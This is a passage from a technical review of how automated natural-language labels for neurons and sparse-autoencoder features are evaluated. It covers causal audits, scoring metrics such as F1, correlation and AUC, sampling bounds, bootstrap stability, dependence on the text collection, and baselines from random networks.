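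Choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers. For numbers, the labels did better than random choice but much worse than correlation. That gap is partly due to the correlation method using the test inputs, which GPT-4 did not see. But this doesn't explain why the labels otherwise did only about as well as random choice. Huang and colleagues point out that someone using the labels to decide which neurons to edit might as well choose at random.

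One objection, though, is that the test requires more of a neuron than its label implies. Huang and colleagues filled each template only with strings that fit the concept, so every swap exchanged one number for another or one verb for another. A neuron that was equally active on all numbers would fit the label "numbers" perfectly, yet swapping its activation between "two miles" and "five miles" would change nothing, because the two activations would be the same. To pass, the neuron would have to encode which number is present, while the label implies only that it detects numbers. The paper's definition also allows strings outside the concept, such as "college" in place of a year, and swaps of that kind would have been a closer test of the labels.

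A label can therefore fail this half of the audit and still be a true description of the neuron's inputs, though it remains unreliable for editing the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction for sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models. Features in early layers tend to have a clear relation to the input, while features with a clear effect on the output appear mostly in later layers.

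The results also raise doubts about the neuron as a unit of explanation. Swapping every neuron in the first layer strongly affected the answers, but in middle and later layers Huang and colleagues had to swap several consecutive layers to get a strong effect. The 20% of first-layer neurons that correlated best with a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons, and swapping a single neuron did not change the answer in any task. They conclude that individual neurons are probably not the best unit for explaining what a model does, and are more hopeful about groups of neurons that act together. On that view, the weak explanations are not entirely due to GPT-4's limitations, since OpenAI asked it to describe parts that do very little alone.

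### Labels that could mean several things

Because Huang and colleagues threw out ambiguous sentences, the precision of 0.64 applies only where they could tell what the label covered, and often they could not. One of OpenAI's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This covers only full stops if "specifically" narrows the label, but also question marks and exclamation marks if the word only adds emphasis. For a neuron that is active only on full stops, the label's precision is 1 on the narrow reading and 1/3 on the broad one, if each mark counts equally. The label "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" doesn't make clear whether 1995 counts. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might cover every word that begins with those two letters, or every negative prefix, including "un" and "in".

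Vagueness is useful in conversation, where people can use a few words to talk about almost anything and settle the details by asking each other. Someone reading a neuron label usually has no one to ask. The phrase "related to", common in OpenAI's labels, is particularly troublesome because nearly any result is consistent with it.

Huang and colleagues consider restricting GPT-4 to a part of English with fixed rules of interpretation. But they argue that readers would then need special training to understand the labels, so it may be better to use something that already has exact rules, such as a programming language.

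Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried a language of this kind. It has one form for an exact string, one for all the grammatical variants of a word and one for a category of meaning, and ways to combine them and restrict them to a context. For example, a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m." is labeled `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. On sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, these labels were about as accurate as English ones and more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature repeatedly from different example texts, it produced the identical label 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two methods that use English.

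The need for special training was less of an obstacle than Huang and colleagues feared. In one study, 24 AI experts saw a short description of the language and one example, then wrote phrases that should activate a feature and a near miss that should not. For 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well with the structured label as with the English one.

Some vagueness remains, however, because a category of meaning is just an English word in brackets. An exact string leaves little room for argument, but someone has to decide what belongs to a category. Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Its label, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly implies that "guitarist" should activate it too. Another feature responds to days of the week within full sentences. Given only `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote a single word such as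 "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The wordier English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led them to write longer phrases that activated it.

There is also a case for leaving labels vague when they are the starting point for an investigation, since a researcher who reads "related to pizza" at least knows which sentences to try first. Huang and colleagues accept this use, but object to people making decisions based on a label without knowing its error rates. The case for vague labels holds as long as someone later tests them, which will require replacing "related to" with a claim that a test could contradict.

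### Newer models and sparse-autoencoder features

No one appears to have exactly repeated both halves of the audit on a newer model, but several groups have run tests similar to one of them.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full repeat. It scored labels for about 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or features from one layer of each model. One of its measures, clarity, is related to Huang and colleagues' precision. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and clarity is high if these activate the neuron more than random texts do. Another measure, purity, is closer to recall. It is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label, averaged over every possible threshold for "active", so that faint responses no longer count as much as strong ones.

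Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support the audit at its weakest point. Among the neuron labels that Transluce had chosen by simulation score, the top tenth did only marginally better on clarity than the whole sample, and did worse on purity. Since the whole sample covers a wide range of scores, a narrow range can't explain this.

Puri and colleagues also compared neurons in Gemma-2-2B with sparse-autoencoder features from the same model. The features had higher purity (0.69 against 0.61), as one would hope if they are less polysemantic. But they had lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67), because many of their labels were close but not exact. For example, one feature that responded to the idiom "under one's belt" was labelled "belt", but texts about belts did not activate it.

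*FADE* measures causal effect by turning a neuron or feature up or down and recording how much text about the labelled concept increases, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for features. This method, called steering, is a cruder intervention than an interchange, and it can't detect a neuron that suppresses a concept. Still, the neuron result is as discouraging as the one from GPT-2 XL.

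Gur-Arieh and colleagues also modelled their input test on the audit, but their test compares only average activations, so it is much easier to pass. If a neuron responds only to "2000", the label "year 2000 and 2001" would still pass. The high pass rate of neuron labels on this test therefore doesn't rule out precision as low as Huang and colleagues found.

For sparse-autoencoder features, a Type I error may also come from the feature itself. To distinguish this from an error in the label, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They showed a language model the texts that activate a feature, had it write similar ones, and counted how often the feature was active on those. Most features in their Gemma-2-2B autoencoder did well, but 82 of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 were active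 on no more than half of the new texts. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. For such features, even a perfect description of the concept would have low precision. One known cause is that a feature for a broad concept, such as mathematics, can stay inactive when a feature for a narrower one, such as algebra, is active in its place.

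Other errors plainly come from the label. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature with a published label about web development. Texts matching the label did not activate the feature at all, but the programming language Dart did. Another feature, labelled "third-person singular verbs", responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were picked to show off a new method, but *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also reports that feature labels tend to be too broad. It recommends testing a label on sentences that fall just outside it, since an overly broad label will pass a comparison with random text.

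Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of error in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" as those more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. The team inserted into ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature, or short phrases containing them. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro searched for text without reasoning that activated the feature and for paraphrased reasoning that did not. It found counterexamples for every feature, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One example of text without reasoning was a complaint that begins "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise".

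The search stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, and a capable model could probably find that many for most labels, even "days of the week". The zero is therefore partly due to how strict an if-and-only-if claim is. The inserted words are better evidence because they suggest a specific and much less interesting label for most of the features.

The causal half of the audit has had more direct successors, including *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that applies interchange interventions to groups of neurons and to learned features. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used RAVEL's data on cities to look for features that encode a city's country but not its continent. Replacing the country features for Paris with those for Tokyo should change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but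 leave its output for the continent as Europe. The paper averages the success rates for changing the country and preserving the continent, so an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50%.

In layer 5, swapping neurons scored about 73%. The best sparse autoencoder scored 70%, and the others scored between 44% and 64%. Directions that the researchers trained specifically for this task scored 94%, so the information was there. Mueller and colleagues ran similar comparisons on larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Trained directions again did best, and sparse-autoencoder features were again no better than neurons.

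These experiments test the features rather than their labels, because a training procedure selected the features without anyone reading their descriptions. They still weaken the reply that the audit failed only because OpenAI labelled neurons rather than features. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap between finding a feature and showing that it matters. Of 22 features in Gemma models that passed a strict test for involvement in translation, only one had robust causal effects across languages.

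## Choosing the score that compares a label with a neuron

OpenAI scored its labels by correlation, Huang and colleagues audited them with F1, and other researchers have used other scores, usually without justifying the choice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores. They took labels that fitted their neurons, made the labels worse in known ways, and checked which scores went down.

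### Two lists of numbers

Nearly every evaluation of a neuron label compares two lists of values for a probing dataset of $n$ inputs. The list $a$ holds the neuron's activation on each input, and the list $c$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for how far the label applies to each input. The score is some function $s(a, c)$. Evaluations differ in the formula for $s$, who or what fills in $c$, whether an entry stands for a whole input or for one token or pixel, and which inputs are chosen. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier evaluation methods into this framework, which they call NeuronEval.

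Some formulas need yes-or-no entries, so a function $B$ first turns the high entries into 1 and the rest into 0. For activations, "high" might mean the top 5%.

The usual check for image models is to show people the pictures that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits. Here $c$ is the share of raters who agree, and the score is recall:

$$s_{\text{recall}} = \frac{B(a) \cdot B(c)}{\|B(a)\|_1},$$

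where $\|\cdot\|_1$ counts the ones. Recall is cheap to measure because nobody has to rate the pictures on which the neuron is inactive.

Network Dissection takes $c$ from its marked images, pixel by pixel, and divides the overlap by everything that either list covers. The result is called intersection over union:

$$s_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{B(a) \cdot B(c)}{\|B(a)\|_1 + \|B(c)\|_1 - B(a) \cdot B(c)}.$$

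In OpenAI's pipeline, $c$ is GPT-4's list of simulated activations, one per token, and $s$ is the Pearson correlation. So crowds of raters, annotated photographs and language models are all ways of producing $c$.

The shared notation also clears up confusion over the terms "precision" and "recall". Oikarinen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Researchers who treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two terms, and an early study with human raters used "precision" for what is called recall here.

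### A neuron for pets

Suppose a neuron is active only on pets, and a dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron's list is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The list for the label "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the list for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
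| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", because the neuron is active on every dog and on the only cat. Intersection over union falls when a label misses pictures that activate the neuron or covers pictures that don't, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

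Correlation also picks "pet", while "dog" gets 0.71 and "cat" gets 0.45. It is undefined for "animal" because that label applies to every picture, which makes the formula divide by zero. If we add a picture of an empty beach, "animal" gets 0.35.

### Spoiling a correct label

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Each starts from a label that suits the neuron and damages its list $c$. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad. It changes each 0 to a 1 with probability

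$$\frac{\|c\|_1}{n - \|c\|_1},$$

so that the label applies to about twice as many inputs as before. A reliable score should drop in both tests. The size of the drop doesn't matter, as long as it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tests covered real neurons in eight settings, from image classifiers to GPT-2 XL. Many were output neurons, whose correct label is known. Each hidden neuron was labeled with the category that overlapped best with its activity. The tests also covered simulated neurons that match a concept exactly, with the concept present in anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A score passes if it drops more than 90% of the time, on average, in each test and for both real and simulated neurons.

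The table lists the results on real neurons for ten of the scores. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the averages. AUC is the chance that an input on which the neuron is active has a higher entry in $c$ than an input on which it is inactive. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs for $c$.

| Score | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when there are extra labels |
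|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only the last five scores in the table pass, and none of the eight left out of it do. F1 and intersection over union (IoU) amount to one choice, because F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$ and the two always rank labels in the same order. They also pass only on average. For the output neurons of a model that classifies places, both scores dropped for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing.

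Real labels aren't wrong at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real categories. They replaced a class with the next broader one, or a broad class with its largest subclass. When the label was too broad, correlation still dropped for 99.6% of neurons, but recall didn't drop for any.

### Why rare concepts cause most failures

Take an ideal neuron that is active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, and a label that covers all of those inputs plus an equal number of others. Then

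$$F_1 = \frac{2\gamma}{2\gamma + \gamma} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \gamma .$$

F1 falls by a third however rare the concept is. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and neuron agree, falls only by $\gamma$. A single ImageNet class covers about one picture in a thousand, so a label twice as broad as it should be is still 99.9% accurate, as is a label that applies to nothing. AUC has the same problem, dropping by less than 0.001 in the extra-labels test at this frequency. When a concept covers a tenth of the inputs, almost every score except recall drops noticeably in this test. But sparse-autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs, so their labels usually describe rare concepts.

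One remedy is to test on equal numbers of active and inactive examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, scoring labels by AUC on up to 50 of each. But a label's precision can be much higher on a balanced sample than in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in a thousand, and its label fits all of those passages plus 1% of the others. The label's precision is about 99% on a balanced sample but about 9% in ordinary text, where it picks out about ten wrong passages for every right one.

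A small balanced sample will usually miss this fault. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used feature labels to judge 15 active and 15 inactive passages. Their averaged judgements reached an AUC of 0.92 with no false alarms. But labels that wrongly fit 1% of inactive passages would have an 86% chance of producing no false alarms on 15 of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 harder inactive examples, chosen because a similar feature is active on them. These are much more likely to expose a label that is slightly too broad.

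### The flaw in top-and-random sampling

Oikarinen and colleagues imitated OpenAI's mix of top-activating and random texts by using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. With this sample, correlation dropped for 60.3% of neurons in the extra-labels test, instead of 99.9%.

As with the label "year 2000 and 2001", the error is too rare to turn up reliably among a few random inputs. If the concept appears in 1% of inputs, a label twice as broad is wrong on another 1%, and 25 random inputs include at least one of these errors about 22% of the time. In the simulation of such a neuron, the score dropped 22.6% of the time.

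*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" got a high score. EleutherAI warns that its own detection and fuzzing tests also lean towards recall, because random counterexamples measure precision poorly.

Oikarinen and colleagues think this flaw explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among labels with high simulation scores. I think it explains only the low precision. Recall in the audit was even lower, and a score that leans towards recall should have detected that. It probably didn't because top texts test recall only for the strongest activations, whereas the audit counted any activation above zero. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that the inputs behind weaker activations are often very different from those behind the strongest, and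 that the highest activations account for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect.

The mix of texts can also raise the score of a prediction that has nothing to do with the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) rescored 400 neurons from OpenAI's release. GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. The correlation was 0.23 for a rule that ignores the label and the words, and predicts 1 throughout the five top texts and 0 everywhere else. GPT-4 could not have used this rule, because it was not told which texts were the top ones. But a score of 0.2 on such a sample needn't reflect any knowledge of which words activate the neuron.

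Chen found a similar giveaway in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, where the inactive examples have more marked words. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number those examples have, scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5. The language models that read the labels scored 0.84. When Chen evened out the number of marks, the score of the one original model he could rerun hardly changed, so it had not been relying on them. He does not find that published rankings of features are wrong, but he recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use the label.

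Oversampling the top inputs doesn't bias the score if the score corrects for it. In Oikarinen and colleagues' sample, an input from the top 0.2% was about 500 times as likely to appear as any other, so it should count for about 1/500 as much. This correction makes the score right on average but very noisy, because a sample of 50 still seldom includes the inputs that would show a label is too broad. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore used a cheap image model to estimate which images contain the concept. They sampled more heavily from images that this estimate and the neuron's activation suggested would be informative, then applied the correction. Paying people to label all 50,000 images for one neuron-label pair would cost about $600. With this method and a better way of combining ratings, they evaluated 1,000 pairs for $2,160.

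The best labelling method in that study, Linear Explanations, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Two recent methods that have language models study the top images did no better than simpler ones. Two of the study's researchers had developed Linear Explanations. It was the only method tested that tries to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, so a score that covers the whole range favours it.

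### Neurons whose function is known

A score could change as it should when labels are spoiled and still rank the wrong label above the right one. To check this, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neuron for an ImageNet class or the one GPT-2 uses to predict a particular token. They scored every neuron with every candidate label, more than a million pairs according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

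Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 over ten settings, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). Correlation on a top-and-random sample scored 0.66, slightly below recall. Precision scored 0.80, almost the same as F1, despite failing the missing-labels test. Correlation may have scored higher than F1 and precision partly because it uses the full activations, while they need a cut-off that discards information.

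Two of the settings repeat the pets example on a large scale. When 1,000 ImageNet classes served as both the neurons and the candidate labels, recall scored 0.999. Few of those classes contain one another, so there were few overly broad labels to choose. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, recall fell to 0.08 and top-and-random correlation fell from 0.999 to 0.44, while ordinary correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94.

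Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to a neuron's activations, a fault that neither of the label-spoiling tests detects. Adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons cut the score from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer could cancel such a shift by adjusting its constants. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead because it subtracts the average, so the shift doesn't affect it.

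Passing their tests is necessary for a reliable score but not sufficient. They also caution that output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden neurons that people want to explain. Failing a test only rules out using a score alone. Recall and precision both fail, but F1, which combines them, passes. Combining recall and precision is useful when a model generates inputs to fit the label. Such evaluations usually treat all other inputs as lacking the concept, even though some contain it, so $c$ is missing labels from the start and the scores tend to favour narrow labels. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using generated sentences only for precision.

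### Whether a score amounts to a definition

Agreeing to use correlation on a properly weighted sample would settle how to trade one kind of error against another, but not who fills in $c$ or which inputs to use. On the six animal pictures, "pet" and "cat or dog" have identical lists, so all 18 scores must treat them as equal. Only a new picture, such as one of a goldfish in a bowl, could separate them. The choice of inputs also matters in practice. When Van der Ben and colleagues kept the score fixed and changed the collection of text, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one general web collection overlapped with the top ten on another less than chance would predict. Yan and colleagues derive error bounds for several scores, which help with sampling noise but cannot show that a score measures the right thing.

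*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) proves that no score for yes-or-no predictions can have all three of these desirable properties: correcting an error always improves the score, the score behaves like a distance, and random predictions get the same average score however many inputs they cover. F1 lacks the last property. For a neuron that is active on half of all inputs, a random label covering a tenth of all inputs gets an F1 of about 0.17, and the label "anything at all" gets 0.67. Random labels have an average correlation of zero however many inputs they cover, so correlation must lack at least one of the other two properties.

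The choice then depends on what the label is for. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) distinguishes the mathematical properties of a score from the requirements of the problem. Suppose a company uses a neuron labelled "instructions for making weapons" as an alarm. If the label is scored as a prediction of when the neuron fires, low precision means the alarm misses some instructions, and low recall means it goes off for other reasons. If the company fears missed instructions far more than false alarms, it has no reason to weigh the two errors as F1 or correlation does.

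The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues covers only what activates a unit, and they do not claim to have defined an explanation in general. They consider the unit's effect on the output equally important, and call leaving it out perhaps the framework's most significant limitation. They also doubt that every neuron has a single correct label, so they reject evaluations that compare a label with a supposedly correct one written by a person.

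Even when no label is correct, a score can still rank the candidates, so the top-ranked label may be bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that label scores depend on both the quality of the label and the interpretability of the unit. A correlation of 0.2 could come from a careless label for a simple neuron or from the best possible label for one that is hard to interpret. None of the 18 formulas sets a minimum score for a label to count as an explanation. A formal definition would need to set one or allow explanations to come in degrees.

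## Sampling error, chance matches and the choice of test inputs

Whatever score it uses, a pipeline tests candidate labels on a sample of inputs and keeps the one that scores best. Part of that label's lead over the others may be luck. Even if the lead is real, the label may fit only the kind of text in the sample, or describe something that a network with random weights would respond to just as well. Luck is the easiest of these three problems to deal with because statisticians have long studied it, and Yan and colleagues have applied statistical methods to neuron labels.

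### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues observe that labelling a neuron is roughly the reverse of training an image classifier. Training starts with human labels and searches for a network whose outputs match them, while a labelling pipeline starts with a neuron and searches for a human concept that matches its activations. The theory of when a trained network will do well on new data should therefore also apply to neuron labels.

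To use that theory, they define a concept as a function $c$ that takes an input and gives the probability that the concept is present. "Dog" gives a number near 1 for a picture of a spaniel and near 0 for a picture of a bus. Given a set $C$ of candidate concepts and a probing dataset $D$, the pipeline picks

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c \in C} \hat s(f, c; D),$$

where $\hat s$ is the score of concept $c$ for neuron $f$ on $D$. What we want to know is $s(f, c)$, the score over the whole population of inputs that $D$ came from.

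Their theorem limits the difference between the two. If $C$ is finite and $D$ is a random sample of independent inputs, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\max_{c \in C} |\hat s(f, c; D) - s(f, c)| \le r\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{|C|}\right).$$

For any single concept, the error in its score exceeds $r(\delta')$ with probability at most $\delta'$. The proof sets $\delta' = \delta/|C|$ for each of the $|C|$ concepts, so the probability that any of their errors exceeds $r(\delta/|C|)$ is at most $\delta$.

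A corollary concerns the label that the pipeline picks. If $c^*$ is the best concept in $C$, then

$$s(f, \hat c) \ge s(f, c^*) - 2r .$$

The factor of 2 arises because the winning concept's score on the sample may be too high by up to $r$, while the truly best concept's score may be too low by up to $r$.

The size of $r$ depends on the score. For accuracy and for AUC (here, the chance that an input with the concept activates the neuron more than an input without it), the formulas are

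$$r_{\text{acc}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2n}}, \qquad r_{\text{AUC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $\rho$ is the share of them that contain the concept, and $\delta' = \delta/|C|$. The table works out some illustrations, which are not results from the paper, for 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence.

| Score | Candidate labels | $r$ | Guaranteed gap, $2r$ |
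|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,000 concepts | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| AUC, concept in half of inputs | 1,000 concepts | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| AUC, concept in 0.1% of inputs | 1,000 concepts | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Accuracy | Every 20-token label from a 50,000-token vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.21 |

AUC never exceeds 1, so a gap of 1.46 guarantees nothing. Only ten of the 10,000 inputs contain the concept, and it would take about 2.1 million inputs to bring the gap down to 0.1. Precision has the same problem, because it also depends on those ten inputs. (Yan and colleagues swap the two terms and call it recall.)

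The figure for accuracy is no more useful for rare concepts, even though it looks much better. A guarantee to within 0.046 can't rule out even a label that applies to nothing. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged fastest for both common and rare concepts, so choosing a score for its fast convergence would mean choosing one that fails the label-spoiling tests. They found no formula for correlation, which passes those tests, and could only observe that its error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on artificial data and on ImageNet.

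The last row of the table is meant to represent a language model that can write any short label. There are about $10^{94}$ such labels, but $r$ grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so it rises from 0.023 to no more than 0.10. Even 0.10 is pessimistic, since most strings of 20 tokens are gibberish and many of the rest mean the same thing. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not account for such relations between concepts.

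Writing labels from one set of inputs and scoring them on another avoids most of this penalty, because $C$ then contains only the labels that reach the scoring stage. With 10,000 fresh inputs, $r$ is about 0.014 for a single label and about 0.019 for 25 candidate labels, the number Transluce used. But the bound still requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply to the mix of top-activating and random texts that OpenAI used.

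### Resampling the test inputs

Yan and colleagues also use the bootstrap, a standard technique, to check how much a label depends on the particular sample. From a probing dataset of $n$ inputs, they draw $n$ at random with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. They label the neuron on this new dataset and repeat the procedure $K$ times. They then collect the labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers at least $t$ of the runs. For example, if 100 runs produce "signage" 70 times, "slogan" 26 times and "shop" 4 times, then with $t = 95$ the method reports "signage" and "slogan".

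They prove a guarantee that this set contains the best concept $c^*$, assuming that $c^*$ is in $C$ and beats every other concept by some margin $\Delta$. The argument is short, although the paper prints the resulting formula in two versions that disagree. If the set covers at least $t$ runs, $c^*$ can be missing only if it won at most $K - t$ of them. If each run independently picks $c^*$ with probability at least $1 - p$, then

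$$P(c^* \in S) \ge P\big(\text{Binomial}(K, 1-p) > K - t\big).$$

With $K = 100$ and $t = 95$, this is practically certain even when $p$ is one half.

It is hard to show that $p$ is that small. The value of $p$ comes from the earlier bound, by solving $r(p/|C|) = \Delta/2$. For accuracy with 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, this equation gives no value of $p$ below 1 unless $c^*$ beats every rival by at least 0.039. Few labels will have such a lead if $C$ also contains near-synonyms, such as "car" and "automobile". The runs also aren't independent, because they all reuse the same original inputs. If those inputs are unusual, the runs will tend to go wrong together. It is safer to treat the bootstrap as a measure of stability than to rely on the guarantee.

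It is informative as a measure of stability. Yan and colleagues applied it, on three image classifiers, to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-and-text model to choose labels. The table gives the average share of runs that gave a neuron its most frequent label and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
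|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.11) | 51.2% (5.93) | 53.7% (5.61) |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% (2.08) | 91.3% (1.34) | 27.8% (6.99) |

A pipeline that prints a single label for each ConvNeXt neuron doesn't show the considerable uncertainty in those labels. Checking this uncertainty takes little extra computation, since the network's activations need computing only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 bootstrap runs added about 30% to the running time.

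A label can be stable and still describe the neuron poorly. If $C$ contained only "dog" and "bus", a neuron that responds to all pets would be labelled "dog" nearly every time, since "dog" would be the best concept in $C$. A high score, even a precisely measured one, also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron. Both methods are limited to inputs from the same source as the probing dataset.

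### One neuron, several collections of text

Researchers might confidently give the same neuron completely different labels depending on where their inputs come from. The best-known evidence is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, which Sharkey and colleagues describe. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

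To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gathered about 625,000 sentences from four collections. They showed annotators ten sentences at a time and asked whether the sentences had something in common. The ten were either the strongest inputs for a neuron, the strongest inputs for a random direction in the layer's activations, or ten random sentences from one collection. The annotators did not know whether they were looking at a random set.

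| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Random sentences showed the patterns less often than the selected sentences did, so the patterns were real properties of the selected sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. The patterns also changed with the text, and the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

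Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. If we go far enough in any direction within one region, we reach a cluster of similar sentences that share a theme, whether or not the direction represents anything in the network. The annotators also contributed, as some found a pattern for nine directions in ten and others for little more than half.

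Treating whatever activates a neuron most across all the collections as its real concept, and the others as weaker responses, would settle only some cases. In 38% of the comparisons between two collections, the top ten activations covered overlapping ranges, so neither theme was clearly stronger.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meanings that were consistent across datasets. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a given neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

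BERT is an old model, and these experiments used one activation per sentence, whereas current pipelines record one per token. But van der Ben and colleagues showed that the problem persists, since changing the text collection reshuffled their top-scoring features. Researchers therefore need to report the kind of text each label holds for. The theorem of Yan and colleagues already requires this, because $s(f, c)$ is undefined without a specified population of inputs.

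### Networks that have learned nothing

The dead salmon result in the neuroscience study arose by chance, because the analysis tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are all random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main activation patterns in the model's layers correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. The paper concedes that correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations.

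Random networks also produce results that no such correction removes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
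- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding

For each autoencoder, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 features, and the team scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to what guessing would produce. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

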